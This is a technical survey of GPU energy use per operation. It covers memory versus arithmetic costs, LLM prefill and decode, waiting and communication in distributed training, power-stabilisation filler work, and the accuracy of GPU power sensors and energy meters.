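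*Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "energy balance point" for the intensity at which arithmetic and memory traffic use equal amounts of energy. On the A100 it is 105 ÷ 0.70 = 150 operations per byte, almost the same as the crossover for speed. On the H100 it is about 180, well below the speed crossover of 295. In an H100 kernel with an intensity of 200, memory limits the speed but arithmetic uses more energy than memory traffic. *Pagoda* reports this combination on the Jetson Orin, a small low-power Nvidia computer.

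Patrou and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Choi and colleagues, explain why the order of the two points matters. If the crossover for speed is at or above the energy balance point, as on the H100, raising a kernel's intensity until it runs at full speed also brings it close to its best energy efficiency. If the crossover is below the energy balance point, reducing memory traffic continues to save energy after the kernel has stopped getting faster.

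### Moving the operands on an A100

The 60-combination test by Kimpson and colleagues covered two data locations, cache and main memory. For the cache case, the GPU repeatedly multiplied the same pair of 2,048-wide matrices. An FP16 pair takes up about 17 MB, which fits in the A100's 40 MB cache. For the main-memory case, the GPU rotated through eight pairs. Newer data pushed each pair out of the cache before the GPU used it again, so the GPU had to fetch it from main memory.

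Fetching the matrices from main memory raised the energy per operation by a median of only 4% across formats and operand values. The formula predicts a similar increase of about 5% for random FP16 values, which used 2.1 pJ per operation. Reading 17 MB for 17 billion operations is roughly 1,000 operations per byte, so at 105 pJ per byte, the reads add about 0.1 pJ per operation.

The result may be slightly too low for FP32 and TF32. A pair of matrices in these formats takes up 34 MB, so some of the data probably didn't fit in the cache even when the GPU used only one pair. The more important limitation is that the test covered only compute-bound multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues expect data location to matter much more in memory-bound kernels, and the factor of 1.04 should not be applied to those kernels.

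### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, 2026). The GPU also stores some intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. In the second phase, decode, it generates the reply one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the whole network, in which the GPU also reads the KV cache for all earlier tokens.

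Intensity differs because the number of tokens processed in each pass differs. A 16-bit parameter is 2 bytes, and each token needs two operations with it. If the GPU processes T tokens in one pass, it does 2T operations for every 2 bytes of parameters, or T operations per byte. Reading a 1,000-token prompt therefore has an intensity of about 1,000 and is compute-bound, while writing a single reply, at one token per pass, has an intensity of about 1 and is memory-bound.

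Providers can raise the intensity of decode by batching, which means generating replies for many users in the same pass. On an H100, the work that uses the parameters would reach the crossover at about 295 replies at once. Batching does not raise the intensity of the work that uses the KV cache, because each user has a different cache. As texts get longer, KV caches account for more of the traffic, which keeps the overall intensity lower.

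Training resembles prefill in that each pass covers thousands of tokens, so the large matrix multiplications are compute-bound. Some steps, such as updating the parameters, do little arithmetic per byte and run on the general-purpose arithmetic units. Karfakis and colleagues put an FP16 operation on those units at 13 pJ, about 18 times as much as on the tensor cores. These steps account for a small share of a training run's operations but a larger share of its energy.

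### Power and energy in the two phases

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured prefill and decode on an H200, using five BF16 models with about 4 billion parameters each. In decode, the GPU drew 147–292 watts, less than half its 700-watt limit. This range covers single replies of up to 32,000 tokens and batches of up to 32 replies of about 1,000 tokens. Prefill used 10.1–13.9 millijoules per token for batches of 32 prompts with 16,000 tokens each. Its matrix multiplications ran at 1.5–1.6 GHz under a 600-watt limit, compared with about 1.83 GHz in decode, so prefill was probably at the power limit.

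A model with 4 billion parameters needs at least 8 billion operations per token in either phase. Prefill used 13.9 millijoules per token, including baseline power, or at most about 1.7 picojoules per operation.

For a single reply, the GPU reads about 8 GB of parameters for every token, which takes at least 1.7 milliseconds at the H200's bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Ma and colleagues found that kernels were running less than half of the time in replies of about 1,000 tokens, so each token took at least 3.3 milliseconds. At about 200 watts, this comes to at least 0.67 joules per token, or 83 pJ per operation. Decode therefore used roughly 50 times as much energy per operation as prefill, although it drew much less power.

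Batching removes most of this extra energy use. When Ma and colleagues increased the batch from 1 to 32 replies of about 1,000 tokens, the energy per token fell more than 20-fold, because the GPU read the parameters once for all 32.

The 83 pJ figure is the energy divided by only the operations that the model requires. Tensor cores multiply blocks at least eight columns wide, so when only one column holds real data, the other seven are padding. The H200's counters therefore showed about 8 executed operations per byte in these kernels rather than 1. Dividing by the executed operations instead would lower the figure to about 10 pJ.

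The padding was greater still on an A100 that Karfakis and colleagues tested with the model Llama-3.1-8B. The GPU executed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. This barely affected the running time because the GPU was waiting for memory, but they estimate that the padding used up to 20.5% of the dynamic energy. They attribute 0.37 pJ to each operation on padding zeros and 0.70 pJ to each one on real values, a factor of 1.9, which is close to the effect of operand values in the 60-combination test.

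### When memory-bound work draws a lot of power

*The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which prefill draws high power for a short time and decode draws lower power over many steps. But a memory-bound GPU can also draw a lot of power. In the table above, an A100 fetching data at full speed draws nearly 300 watts while doing hardly any arithmetic.

Power was low in the H200 tests partly because the software launched each kernel separately, leaving the GPU idle in between. Ma and colleagues warn that the GPU would draw more power with software that avoids these gaps. When they generated long replies in large batches, reading the KV caches kept the memory busy, and the GPU approached its 700-watt limit with the conventional models.

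*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports essentially the same average power in both phases on two much smaller devices, a laptop GPU and a Jetson Orin NX. It attributes this to memory transfers, which use a large part of the power budget on such chips. The two phases can therefore draw similar power even though decode uses far more energy per operation.

Slowing the processor's clock can save energy on memory-bound work with little loss of speed, because main memory has its own clock. Ma and colleagues cut decode energy by 20–32% in replies of up to 4,000 tokens by fixing the processor's clock at a lower frequency. For replies of about 1,000 tokens, lowering the clock from 1,980 MHz to 780 MHz usually reduced speed by about 1% or less. The slowdown was this small partly because the slower kernels used up idle time between launches. Lowering the power limit to 280 watts had almost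 no effect, because decode rarely drew that much power.

Decode's share of total energy depends on the length of the prompt. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy rose linearly with the number of output tokens (R² above 0.99) and that prefill contributed negligibly. Prefill is unlikely to be negligible for long prompts with short replies. At 13.9 millijoules per token, reading a 16,000-token prompt takes about 220 joules, as much as generating roughly 300 tokens at 0.67 joules each.

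### Whole transformer blocks

Memory traffic may also help explain why an INT8 transformer block from Pythia-6.9B used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per extra operation, compared with 0.53 pJ for bare INT8 multiplications of zeros. The gap also includes the effects of the block's FP16 attention and real operand values.

Number format and operand values probably don't explain the whole gap, based on rough limits from other measurements. The most energy-intensive FP16 multiplication in the 60-combination test used 2.19 pJ including baseline power, or about 1.8 pJ without it. Even if every operation in the block had used that much, the energy would still be 0.7 pJ short of the lower figure and 1.4 pJ short of the higher one. That assumption is generous, since most of the multiplications were in INT8.

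Memory traffic could explain the rest. At 105 pJ per byte, moving one extra byte for every 150 operations would add 0.7 pJ per operation, and one for every 75 would add 1.4 pJ. These are plausible amounts of traffic for a block that scales and converts its values between the large multiplications. But scaling and conversion also need arithmetic on the general-purpose units, which would raise the energy too. Running the same block with the memory counters on would show how much of the gap comes from traffic.

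The size of the gap matters more than its cause when estimating operations from energy. Someone who measured the energy per operation of bare INT8 multiplications alone and applied it to this block would overestimate the number of operations by a factor of about five or six.

### A month of jobs on a supercomputer

Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary jobs instead of benchmarks in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. They collected counter readings every 10 seconds from the A100s in the Perlmutter supercomputer during March 2025, covering 75,703 jobs. They estimated the arithmetic intensity at each reading from how busy the FP64 units and the memory were, and classified each job by the majority of its readings. By this measure, 81% of the jobs were memory-bound.

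Memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with a similar number of GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran). Cankur and colleagues suggest that this is because memory traffic takes a lot of energy. The result compares average power, not energy per operation, so it seems to conflict with the lower power of decode.

Idle time may be a better explanation. The researchers measured how unevenly each job used its GPUs, on a scale from 0 for constant activity to near 1 for short bursts. The median was 0.89 for compute-bound jobs and 0.53 for memory-bound ones. So on the least steady GPU of a typical compute-bound job, average activity was 11% of its peak, compared with 47% for a typical memory-bound job. A GPU that is idle for most of an hour averages little more than baseline power, whether its work is compute-bound or memory-bound.

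The classification could also have put some jobs in the wrong group. The energy comparison counted only FP64 arithmetic, so a job that kept the tensor cores busy with 16-bit numbers would be classed as memory-bound. Few jobs on Perlmutter resembled AI training, though. The largest group, 44% of jobs, used only the FP64 units, as many scientific simulations do. A comparison that applied to AI would need jobs with similar levels of activity, sorted by the number format they used, and a count of the operations each job executed.

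## Communication, waiting and idle time

GPUs in a large training run spend part of every step exchanging data and waiting for each other. They do little useful arithmetic in that time but keep drawing power, so waiting usually lowers a GPU's average power while raising its energy per operation.

### One training step

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model. A step then goes as follows:

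1. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch and ends up with its own gradients.
2. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.
3. Each GPU uses the average to update its copy of the parameters.
4. The next step begins. No GPU can get this far until the slowest one has sent its gradients, because the average includes all of them.

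A model that is too large for one GPU needs more communication. In fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU stores a slice of the parameters and collects the rest from the other GPUs shortly before using them. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results before continuing. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU different layers, and GPUs with later layers sit idle until the first activations reach them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the GPUs also send each token to whichever GPUs hold the parameters needed to process it.

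Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, say a typical training step takes one to ten seconds. They assume that arithmetic takes 80% of the step in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In mixture-of-experts models, communication can take more than half of the step.

Some communication adds no time, because a GPU can send data while it calculates. For example, the backward pass starts at the last layer, so the GPU can send that layer's gradients while it works on the earlier ones. Communication that continues when the GPU has no calculations left to overlap with it is called "exposed", and it leaves the arithmetic units idle.

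Suppose a step has 4 seconds of arithmetic and 3 seconds of communication, and 2 seconds of the communication overlap the arithmetic. The step lasts 5 seconds, and the GPUs spend 20% of it waiting. If the developer adds more GPUs and communication grows to 6 seconds, with 2 seconds still overlapping the arithmetic, the step lasts 8 seconds and the GPUs spend half of it waiting.

### Power while waiting

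Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia measured the power draw of GB200 GPUs while developing DWDP, a way to run mixture-of-experts models on several GPUs with less waiting. Attention drew about 96.7% of the power limit, and two-way communication drew 30.5%. An idle GPU drew 12.9%, and the other two figures include this idle power.

These measurements come from inference (running a finished model), but they can illustrate a training step. In the table, a GPU is assumed to draw 96.7% of its power limit during arithmetic and 30.5% while it waits for communication.

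| | Waiting for 20% of the step | Waiting for 50% of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the step (s) | 5 | 8 |
| Average power (% of limit) | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Energy per operation, including baseline (no waiting = 1) | 1.08 | 1.32 |

Average power falls by 24%, but the step takes 60% longer. The energy per operation therefore rises by 22%.

The increase in energy per operation depends heavily on how much power a GPU draws while waiting. If it drew 12.9% of its power limit, the idle level, energy per operation would rise by 10%. If it drew 80% of the limit, energy per operation would rise by 51%, although average power would fall by 5%.

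The higher figure is closer to what Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues found in actual training in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using FSDP and gave each H100 the same amount of work regardless of the number of GPUs. Beyond 128 GPUs, some of the communication could no longer overlap with arithmetic. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs cut the throughput of each GPU by 37%, almost exactly as much as in the example. But power per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so each operation used about 50% more energy. The example would match these results if a waiting GPU drew about 560 watts, or 80% of its power limit.

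Other measurements lie between these extremes or close to idle power. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports about 640 watts per GPU during communication (58% of the B300's limit) and about 135 watts when idle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes H100s whose power drops by 80% when they stop to communicate. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar regular drop across all eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model.

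Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the GPUs communicate. Li and colleagues used copy engines, separate circuits that move data without occupying the processing units. Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, usually runs kernels on the processing units, and these kernels stay active while they wait for data. Runs also differ in how much arithmetic continues during communication. The power GPUs draw while waiting in one run is therefore a poor estimate of what they draw while waiting in another.

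Average power does not reliably show how much work each GPU is doing. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) found that power mostly rose and fell with the number of training examples each GPU processed per hour. But in one series of H100 runs with a weather model, adding GPUs raised the average power each one drew, even though each processed fewer examples per hour.

Waiting uses more energy when the rest of the data centre is included. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned the power supply for about 83,000 GB200s. With each GPU limited to 960 watts, the plan allowed roughly another 400 watts per GPU for the other equipment in its rack and 150 watts for the network between racks. If that equipment drew constant power throughout the step, the 22% increase in the example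 would become about 38%.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

GPUs can also lose time even when the network is fast, because they rarely finish at the same time. In a test by Li and colleagues, four GPUs processed prompts of about 6,400 to 8,000 tokens using a conventional method that makes them wait for each other in every layer. Waiting for slower GPUs took 12% of the time, while the transfers took just under 10%.

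During training, GPUs given the same number of tokens may still run at different speeds. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that some GPUs ran hotter than others because of their position in the server, and slowed their clocks as a result. In one test, a power fault in a server made its GPUs run more than four times slower, which held up the entire job. If healthy GPUs waited for three-quarters of each step at 30.5% of their power limit, they would use almost twice as much energy per operation as they would without waiting.

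Ardestani and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect when they lowered the power limit of one server in a training job. The other servers' power fell too, because they spent more time waiting. When a circuit is close to overloading, Meta's software therefore tries to lower the limits of all the GPUs in a job slightly instead of slowing a few drastically.

Training on graphs, such as networks of linked products, is an extreme case because each batch needs many small pieces of data from other machines. *GreenGNN* (Niam, Kosar and Nine, 2026) found that moving data took 76–85% of the system's energy, while the forward and backward passes took 4–17%. Combining the small requests into larger transfers reduced GPU energy by 36–71% without reducing the model's accuracy. This would save much less energy in language-model training, which already exchanges data in large blocks.

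### When overlap slows the clock

Hiding communication behind arithmetic reduces waiting, but the GPU then has to power both at once. Li and colleagues estimated the combined power by adding the figures for attention and communication and subtracting the idle power, which would otherwise count twice:

96.7% + 30.5% − 12.9% ≈ 114% of the limit

A GPU slows its clock when it cannot sustain a workload at full speed. Li and colleagues compared attention that ran alone, with pauses between repetitions, to attention that ran almost continuously alongside short transfers. In the second case, the clock was 20% slower and attention took 23% longer. Memory was at most about half busy in both cases, so competition for bandwidth is an unlikely cause of the slowdown.

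This comparison may exaggerate the effect of communication, because removing the pauses also gave the GPU less time to recover from high power. In a more realistic test of the whole model, attention took 19% longer with DWDP than with the conventional method, but the GPUs processed the batch in 12% less time because they no longer waited for each other.

Overlapping communication with computation saves less energy than time. Suppose attention and a transfer each take one second alone. Run one after the other, they take two seconds and use as much energy as 1.27 seconds at the power limit. If they run together and take 1.23 seconds at the limit, the time falls by 39% but the energy by only about 4%. Most of the energy saving comes from drawing baseline power for less time.

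*Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of overlapping arithmetic with communication during training, using four Nvidia or AMD GPUs in a single server. Overlap slowed the arithmetic by 18.9% on average and 40% at worst, but doing the two one after the other still took 10.2% longer overall than overlapping them. Overlap also raised peak power by up to 25%, though its effect on energy depends on average power. If overlap raised average power by less than about 10%, it saved energy.

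The power limit caused only part of the slowdowns in these tests, because arithmetic and communication also compete for memory bandwidth. When Lee and colleagues lowered the limit on A100s, the slowdown grew. At 100 watts, a quarter of the usual limit, arithmetic that overlapped with communication took up to twice as long. This result is better evidence that the power limit contributes to the slowdown than of how large the effect is in normal use.

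AMD's MI300X is made of several smaller chips, or dies, so measuring them separately can show where the extra power goes. Some dies do the arithmetic, while others contain a large cache and the connections to memory. In *CompPow*, Aga and Ibrahim (2026) found that when a matrix multiplication overlapped with communication, the cache and connection dies drew more power than during either task alone. Because the whole GPU was at its power limit, the arithmetic dies got less power.

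Aga and Ibrahim then restricted communication to fewer of the GPU's cores. Communication slowed down, but the matrix multiplication ran 4% faster and the two tasks together finished 5% sooner. In a separate test with communication alone, limiting the clock frequency of the arithmetic dies saved 10% of the energy and reduced speed by 1.4%. The training runs they examined had more than one kernel running for up to 47% of the time, so similar adjustments could benefit a complete run, though they did not test this.

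### Gaps between small kernels

A GPU can also sit idle between kernels, as the H200 did in the decode tests. A processor in the server launches each kernel, and the GPU may finish one before the next is ready.

Suppose a GPU draws 900 watts while it runs a kernel and 200 watts during a 5-microsecond gap afterward. If the kernel lasts 100 microseconds, the gap adds about 1% to the energy. If the kernel lasts only 5 microseconds, the gap adds 22%, even though average power is 550 watts instead of 867.

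Zand and colleagues found this combination of low power and high energy when they compared the B200 with the newer B300. ViT-Large, an image model that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, kept both GPUs close to their power limits, and the B300 processed more images per joule. ConvNeXt-Base, which uses many small kernels, gave the opposite result:

| ConvNeXt-Base, inference | B200 | B300 |
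|---|---|---|
| Power (W) | 760 | 396 |
| Images per second, eight GPUs | 52,900 | 9,400 |
| Images per joule, per GPU | 8.8 | 2.9 |

The B300 drew about half as much power as the other chip but used three times as much energy per image, even though the model requires the same operations on both. The images were already in the GPU's memory, so slow data loading cannot explain the difference.

Zand and colleagues suggest that the B300 may have been idle between kernels, or that Nvidia may not yet have optimised the kernels for the new chip. They do not have the measurements to separate these explanations, but another of their results favours the second. Two B300 servers at different organisations ran the model at almost exactly the same speed, which would be surprising if the servers' CPUs were slowing the GPUs down. Recording the whole sequence of kernels and launching it as a single unit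 would remove most of the idle gaps and show how much they affect the results.

### Using energy to keep power steady

The GPUs in a training job stop and start arithmetic together, so their combined power draw can swing by tens of megawatts. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts during arithmetic and 7 megawatts during communication. Power stations cannot adjust their output as quickly as this demand changes. If the swings match the natural frequencies of generator shafts or long power lines, they can also cause growing vibrations.

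Operators can reduce the power swings by giving waiting GPUs extra work. A team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and, when activity drops, starts extra matrix multiplications whose results are not used (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Firefly slowed training by less than 5% and could keep a GPU's power as high as its limit.

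Meta uses similar filler work on its GB200 cluster. Ardestani and colleagues describe a kernel that constantly sends instructions to the tensor cores but yields when the training job needs them. It creates its operands in the registers, so it doesn't need main memory or cache. The filler alone can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, but it slows training by less than 3%.

The GB200 can also keep its power draw above a chosen floor, up to 90% of its power limit. Choukse and colleagues simulated this using power readings from a training job on H100s and found that a 90% floor increased total energy use by 10.5%.

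Drawing more power while waiting increases energy use most in jobs that spend more of their time waiting. In the earlier example, raising a waiting GPU's power from 30.5% to 90% of its limit would increase energy use by 14% if the GPU waited for 20% of the step, and by 47% if it waited for half. Average power would be about 95% of the limit in the first case and 93% in the second, so the two jobs would look nearly the same on a power meter, although the second would do useful operations 37.5% more slowly.

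Filler multiplications also widen the gap between the number of operations a model requires and the number the hardware executes. A counter on the chip would include them, but the 6PD formula does not. Dividing the run's energy by the counter's total could make the run look efficient, even though it used more energy per useful operation.

Batteries avoid most of this waste by charging while the GPUs wait and discharging when arithmetic resumes, although some energy is lost in the process. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines batteries with components that absorb very short power swings. It needs no changes to the training software. Choukse and colleagues recommend using batteries for the regular swings and GPU-level controls for starting and stopping a job, since a battery large enough for those rare events would be expensive.

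Either method also makes it harder to recognise training from its power swings.

### Utilisation in training runs

Developers often report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations the model requires and divides their rate by the chip's peak rate. Fernandez and colleagues measured MFU while splitting a fixed batch of 32 texts across increasing numbers of H100s. It fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, even with the best way of splitting the work at each size. In tests on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, adding GPUs reduced MFU by more than 30%.

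If the GPUs drew 650 watts in both of the smaller tests, which is close to the power measured in the FSDP runs, each required operation used about 1.6 pJ at 40% MFU and 4.4 pJ at 15%, including baseline power. The 4.4 pJ figure may be too high, because GPUs with less work to do probably draw somewhat less power.

Each test ran for only 60 steps, and 32 texts are very few for 256 GPUs. A developer paying for months of training would try to avoid such low utilisation, for example by using larger batches. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly utilisation can fall than of its usual level in commercial training. In its worked example for an image model, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which is higher than either of the smaller tests achieved.

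Energy per operation also depends on why utilisation is low. Waiting increases it, while a slower clock can reduce it by allowing a lower voltage. Recomputing activations adds operations that use energy but do not count towards model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), so it lowers MFU and increases the energy per required operation.

The "GPU utilisation" shown by monitoring tools does not distinguish these cases. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* reports that it stayed at 100% during a deadlock, when training had stopped because the GPUs were all waiting for each other. The paper instead uses each GPU's power draw to diagnose stalled jobs.

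## How accurately energy can be measured and predicted

If two A100s run the same matrix multiplication and one shows a higher energy per operation, that GPU may use more energy, or its sensor may read too high. Built-in GPU sensors are accurate to within about 5% on steady work. They are much less reliable for programs that last under a second, and they don't measure the energy used by the rest of the server. Predicting the energy a known program will use is harder than measuring it, and the best current models are off by 11–14% on average.

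### The sensor on the board

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs measure their own power draw. Current enters the board through small resistors, and a monitoring chip measures the voltage across each one. Dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. For example, if the chip measures 50 millivolts across a 5-milliohm resistor, the current is 10 amps. At a supply voltage of 12 volts, the power is 120 watts.

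The resistors are the main source of error when the workload is steady. If a resistor has 5% more resistance than its rated value, its readings are always 5% too high. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the sensors of about 20 GPUs with an external meter. The errors were proportional to the power and mostly within 5% either way, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. Nvidia's documentation gave a fixed margin of 5 watts.

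A proportional error cancels out in comparisons on a single GPU. The factor of 1.88 for operand values came from one A100, so it would be the same if that card's sensor read 5% high. A 5% error does affect absolute figures, such as the 2.1 pJ for an FP16 operation on random values, which could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.2 pJ. A comparison between an A100 and an H100 includes the errors of both cards' sensors.

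Across thousands of GPUs, the high and low readings should largely cancel, unless the resistors share a bias, perhaps because they came from the same batch.

### Gaps between readings

Each power reading is an average over a short period. To find out how long this period is, Yang and colleagues ran a program that alternated between high and low power and compared the readings with the known pattern.

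On the A100, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only the previous 25 milliseconds. Suppose a GPU switches between 400 watts and 100 watts every 50 milliseconds. Its average power is 250 watts, but every reading will be 400 watts if the measured windows always fall in the high-power half of the cycle, or 100 watts if they always fall in the low-power half. In one test, Yang and colleagues got readings from 80 to 200 watts for the same kernel.

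When the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding a few 25-millisecond pauses shifted the load relative to the measurement windows and reduced the standard deviation to less than 5%.

The H100 has the same gaps only if the user selects the "instant" reading. Its default reading is an average over the last second, which covers the whole period but lags behind changes in power. A kernel that lasts 100 milliseconds therefore moves the reading only a tenth of the way to the kernel's true power. There seem to be no published tests of the averaging period on Blackwell GPUs.

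The gaps matter much less in a long training run. An hour contains 36,000 of the A100's windows. Unless the work repeats in step with the 100-millisecond cycle, these windows cover busy and quiet moments in roughly the right proportions.

The software that records the readings can cause larger errors than the sensor. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 small image networks on an H100 and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. For single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds on average, the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.64. The script was supposed to record ten readings per second, but in 39% of the passes it recorded ten or fewer in total. When Kocher and colleagues read the power through NVML, the library nvidia-smi is built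 on, the correlation rose to 0.99.

### The energy counter

Many Nvidia GPUs also have a counter that adds up the energy used, in millijoules, since the driver was last loaded. Users can find a program's energy by subtracting the counter's value before the program runs from its value afterward, without having to add up power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses the counter because one-second averages cannot separate short bursts of decode from the gaps between them.

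Patrou and colleagues timed the counter on two H100s and found that it updates every 100 milliseconds. A reading can therefore be up to 100 milliseconds out of date, which could ruin a measurement of a 100-millisecond kernel but affects at most 2% of a 5-second one. For this reason, *Kareus* (2026), which describes a system for saving energy in training, repeats each piece of work for 5 seconds. It then lets the GPU cool for another 5 seconds, because power depends on temperature and leftover heat would distort the next test.

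It is also unclear how accurate the counter is. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact because it accumulates energy in hardware. But Kimpson and colleagues note that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter and does not document whether it shares the sensor's gaps. In a steady test on a V100, the counter and the summed power readings agreed to within 1%. This suggests the energy is added up correctly, but both measurements would have the same error if they use the same resistors.

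*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* reports that the energy counter is present on data-centre GPUs, including Blackwell server cards, but missing from the workstation and consumer cards that many university groups own. Those groups have to add up power readings instead.

Neither method can measure a single kernel that lasts less than a millisecond. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) briefly describes FinGraV, a method for AMD's MI300X that runs such a kernel many times, sorts the runs by duration and synchronises the CPU and GPU clocks. The power readings then fall at different points in the kernel, and together they show how its power changes.

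### What each meter includes

A GPU's own sensor covers the board, including the GPU's main memory. A meter on the server's power supply also covers the CPUs, their memory, the fans, network cards, storage and the energy lost in voltage conversion. A meter on the rack adds any shared power supplies and network switches, and one on the building adds cooling and the losses in transformers and cables.

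Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, analysed the power of whole servers with eight H100s. The manufacturer rates these servers at 10.2 kilowatts:

| State of the server | Power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Idle | 1.8 |
| Training an image network in small batches | 4.6 |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.8 |
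| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 8.4 |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 |

Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts at their 700-watt limits. The server drew 7.8 kilowatts while training the language model, so at least 2.2 kilowatts, or 28%, must have gone to other equipment.

That share varies, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. On a server with four H100s, Kocher and colleagues subtracted the power reported by the GPUs, CPUs and memory from the external meter's reading. The remainder was 783 watts when the server was idle, 811 watts when the CPUs were calculating prime numbers, and 941 watts in a stress test of the CPUs and memory. Subtracting the idle remainder during the stress test would wrongly assign 158 watts to the GPUs. This would be a very large error, since the GPU in their single-GPU experiments drew only 146 to 305 watts.

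The external meter was accurate to better than 1%, but it was uncertain how much of the total to assign to the GPUs. A better approach is to measure individual components and the whole server at the same time, as *Where Does the Energy Go?* does on a Blackwell server. It reads the energy counters of the GPUs and CPUs ten times a second and the server's total power once a second. But fans, conversion losses, storage and the main circuit board are still lumped together in an unexplained remainder.

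Software can estimate the remainder reasonably accurately. Code Carbon, a popular tool for reporting emissions, adds the measured energy of the GPUs and CPUs to an estimate for memory of 3 watts per 8 gigabytes. Kocher and colleagues found that its total was wrong by up to 10.3%. Calibrating it on their server reduced the largest error to 8.9%, or to 6.6% when they also estimated in advance how busy the server would be.

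Newkirk and colleagues show how the levels add up using a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers, training a model for 90 days. Their power model predicts 7.3 kilowatts per server. They add 10% for losses in power conversion and another 10% for cooling and other building equipment.

| Where the meter is | Energy over 90 days (GWh) |
|---|---|
| GPU boards | at most 30 |
| Servers, with their share of the network | 39 |
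| Whole building | 48 |

The figure for the boards assumes that every GPU runs at its 700-watt limit throughout. The other two figures are calculated from the rounded inputs, and Newkirk and colleagues give 49 gigawatt-hours for the building. An operation that uses 2 pJ at the board would therefore use at least 3.2 pJ at the building's meter.

The cooling method also affects whether energy is counted at the server or the building. Fans inside a server count towards the server's power, while pumps and chillers outside it count towards the building's. Replacing air cooling with liquid cooling can therefore reduce the servers' measured energy use by more than it reduces the building's.

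### Differences between identical chips

Small manufacturing differences in transistors change how much current each chip leaks and how high a voltage it needs. Cooling also varies with a chip's position in the server or the room. *PAL* (2024), a paper on assigning jobs to GPUs, reports that these differences persist, so a slow GPU tends to stay slow.

Sensor errors alone could account for the 2–3% differences among the four A100s that Kimpson and colleagues compared, so the true variation among the cards could be smaller or larger. Four cards are also too few to show how much a large fleet varies.

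In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran the same FP64 matrix multiplication for at least ten minutes on each of 304 A100s, and repeated this every two weeks for months. The speeds varied by less than 5%. Any one component varied by less than 1% from run to run, so most of the spread came from lasting differences between components.

Some of the spread in speed among these A100s may come from their power sensors. The GPUs were running at their 400-watt limit, which each GPU enforces using its own sensor. One whose sensor reads 5% high will hold its true power to about 380 watts and run slower, even if its circuits are as efficient as the others'. A GPU that was 5% slower would therefore use about 5% more energy per operation only if it drew the same true power as the others.

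Below the power limit, the GPUs differ in power use rather than speed. When Ujeniya and colleagues ran a memory-bound program on 160 of the A100s, speed varied by less than 0.05%, but power use varied widely.

Temperature explained part of the spread among the A100s, which were air-cooled. The hotter ones ran at lower clock speeds. Among 384 water-cooled H100s, which all stayed close to 53°C, temperature made no difference. The H100s whose memory drew more power were slower, because this left less of the 700-watt limit for the processor.

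An older survey, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022), found much more variation. It tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large clusters. Performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22% between GPUs of the same model in the same cluster, and the worst GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median one. This survey used several applications and different hardware from the newer one, so comparing the two does not show that newer GPUs are more uniform. An inspector who tested only a few cards could easily miss the outliers.

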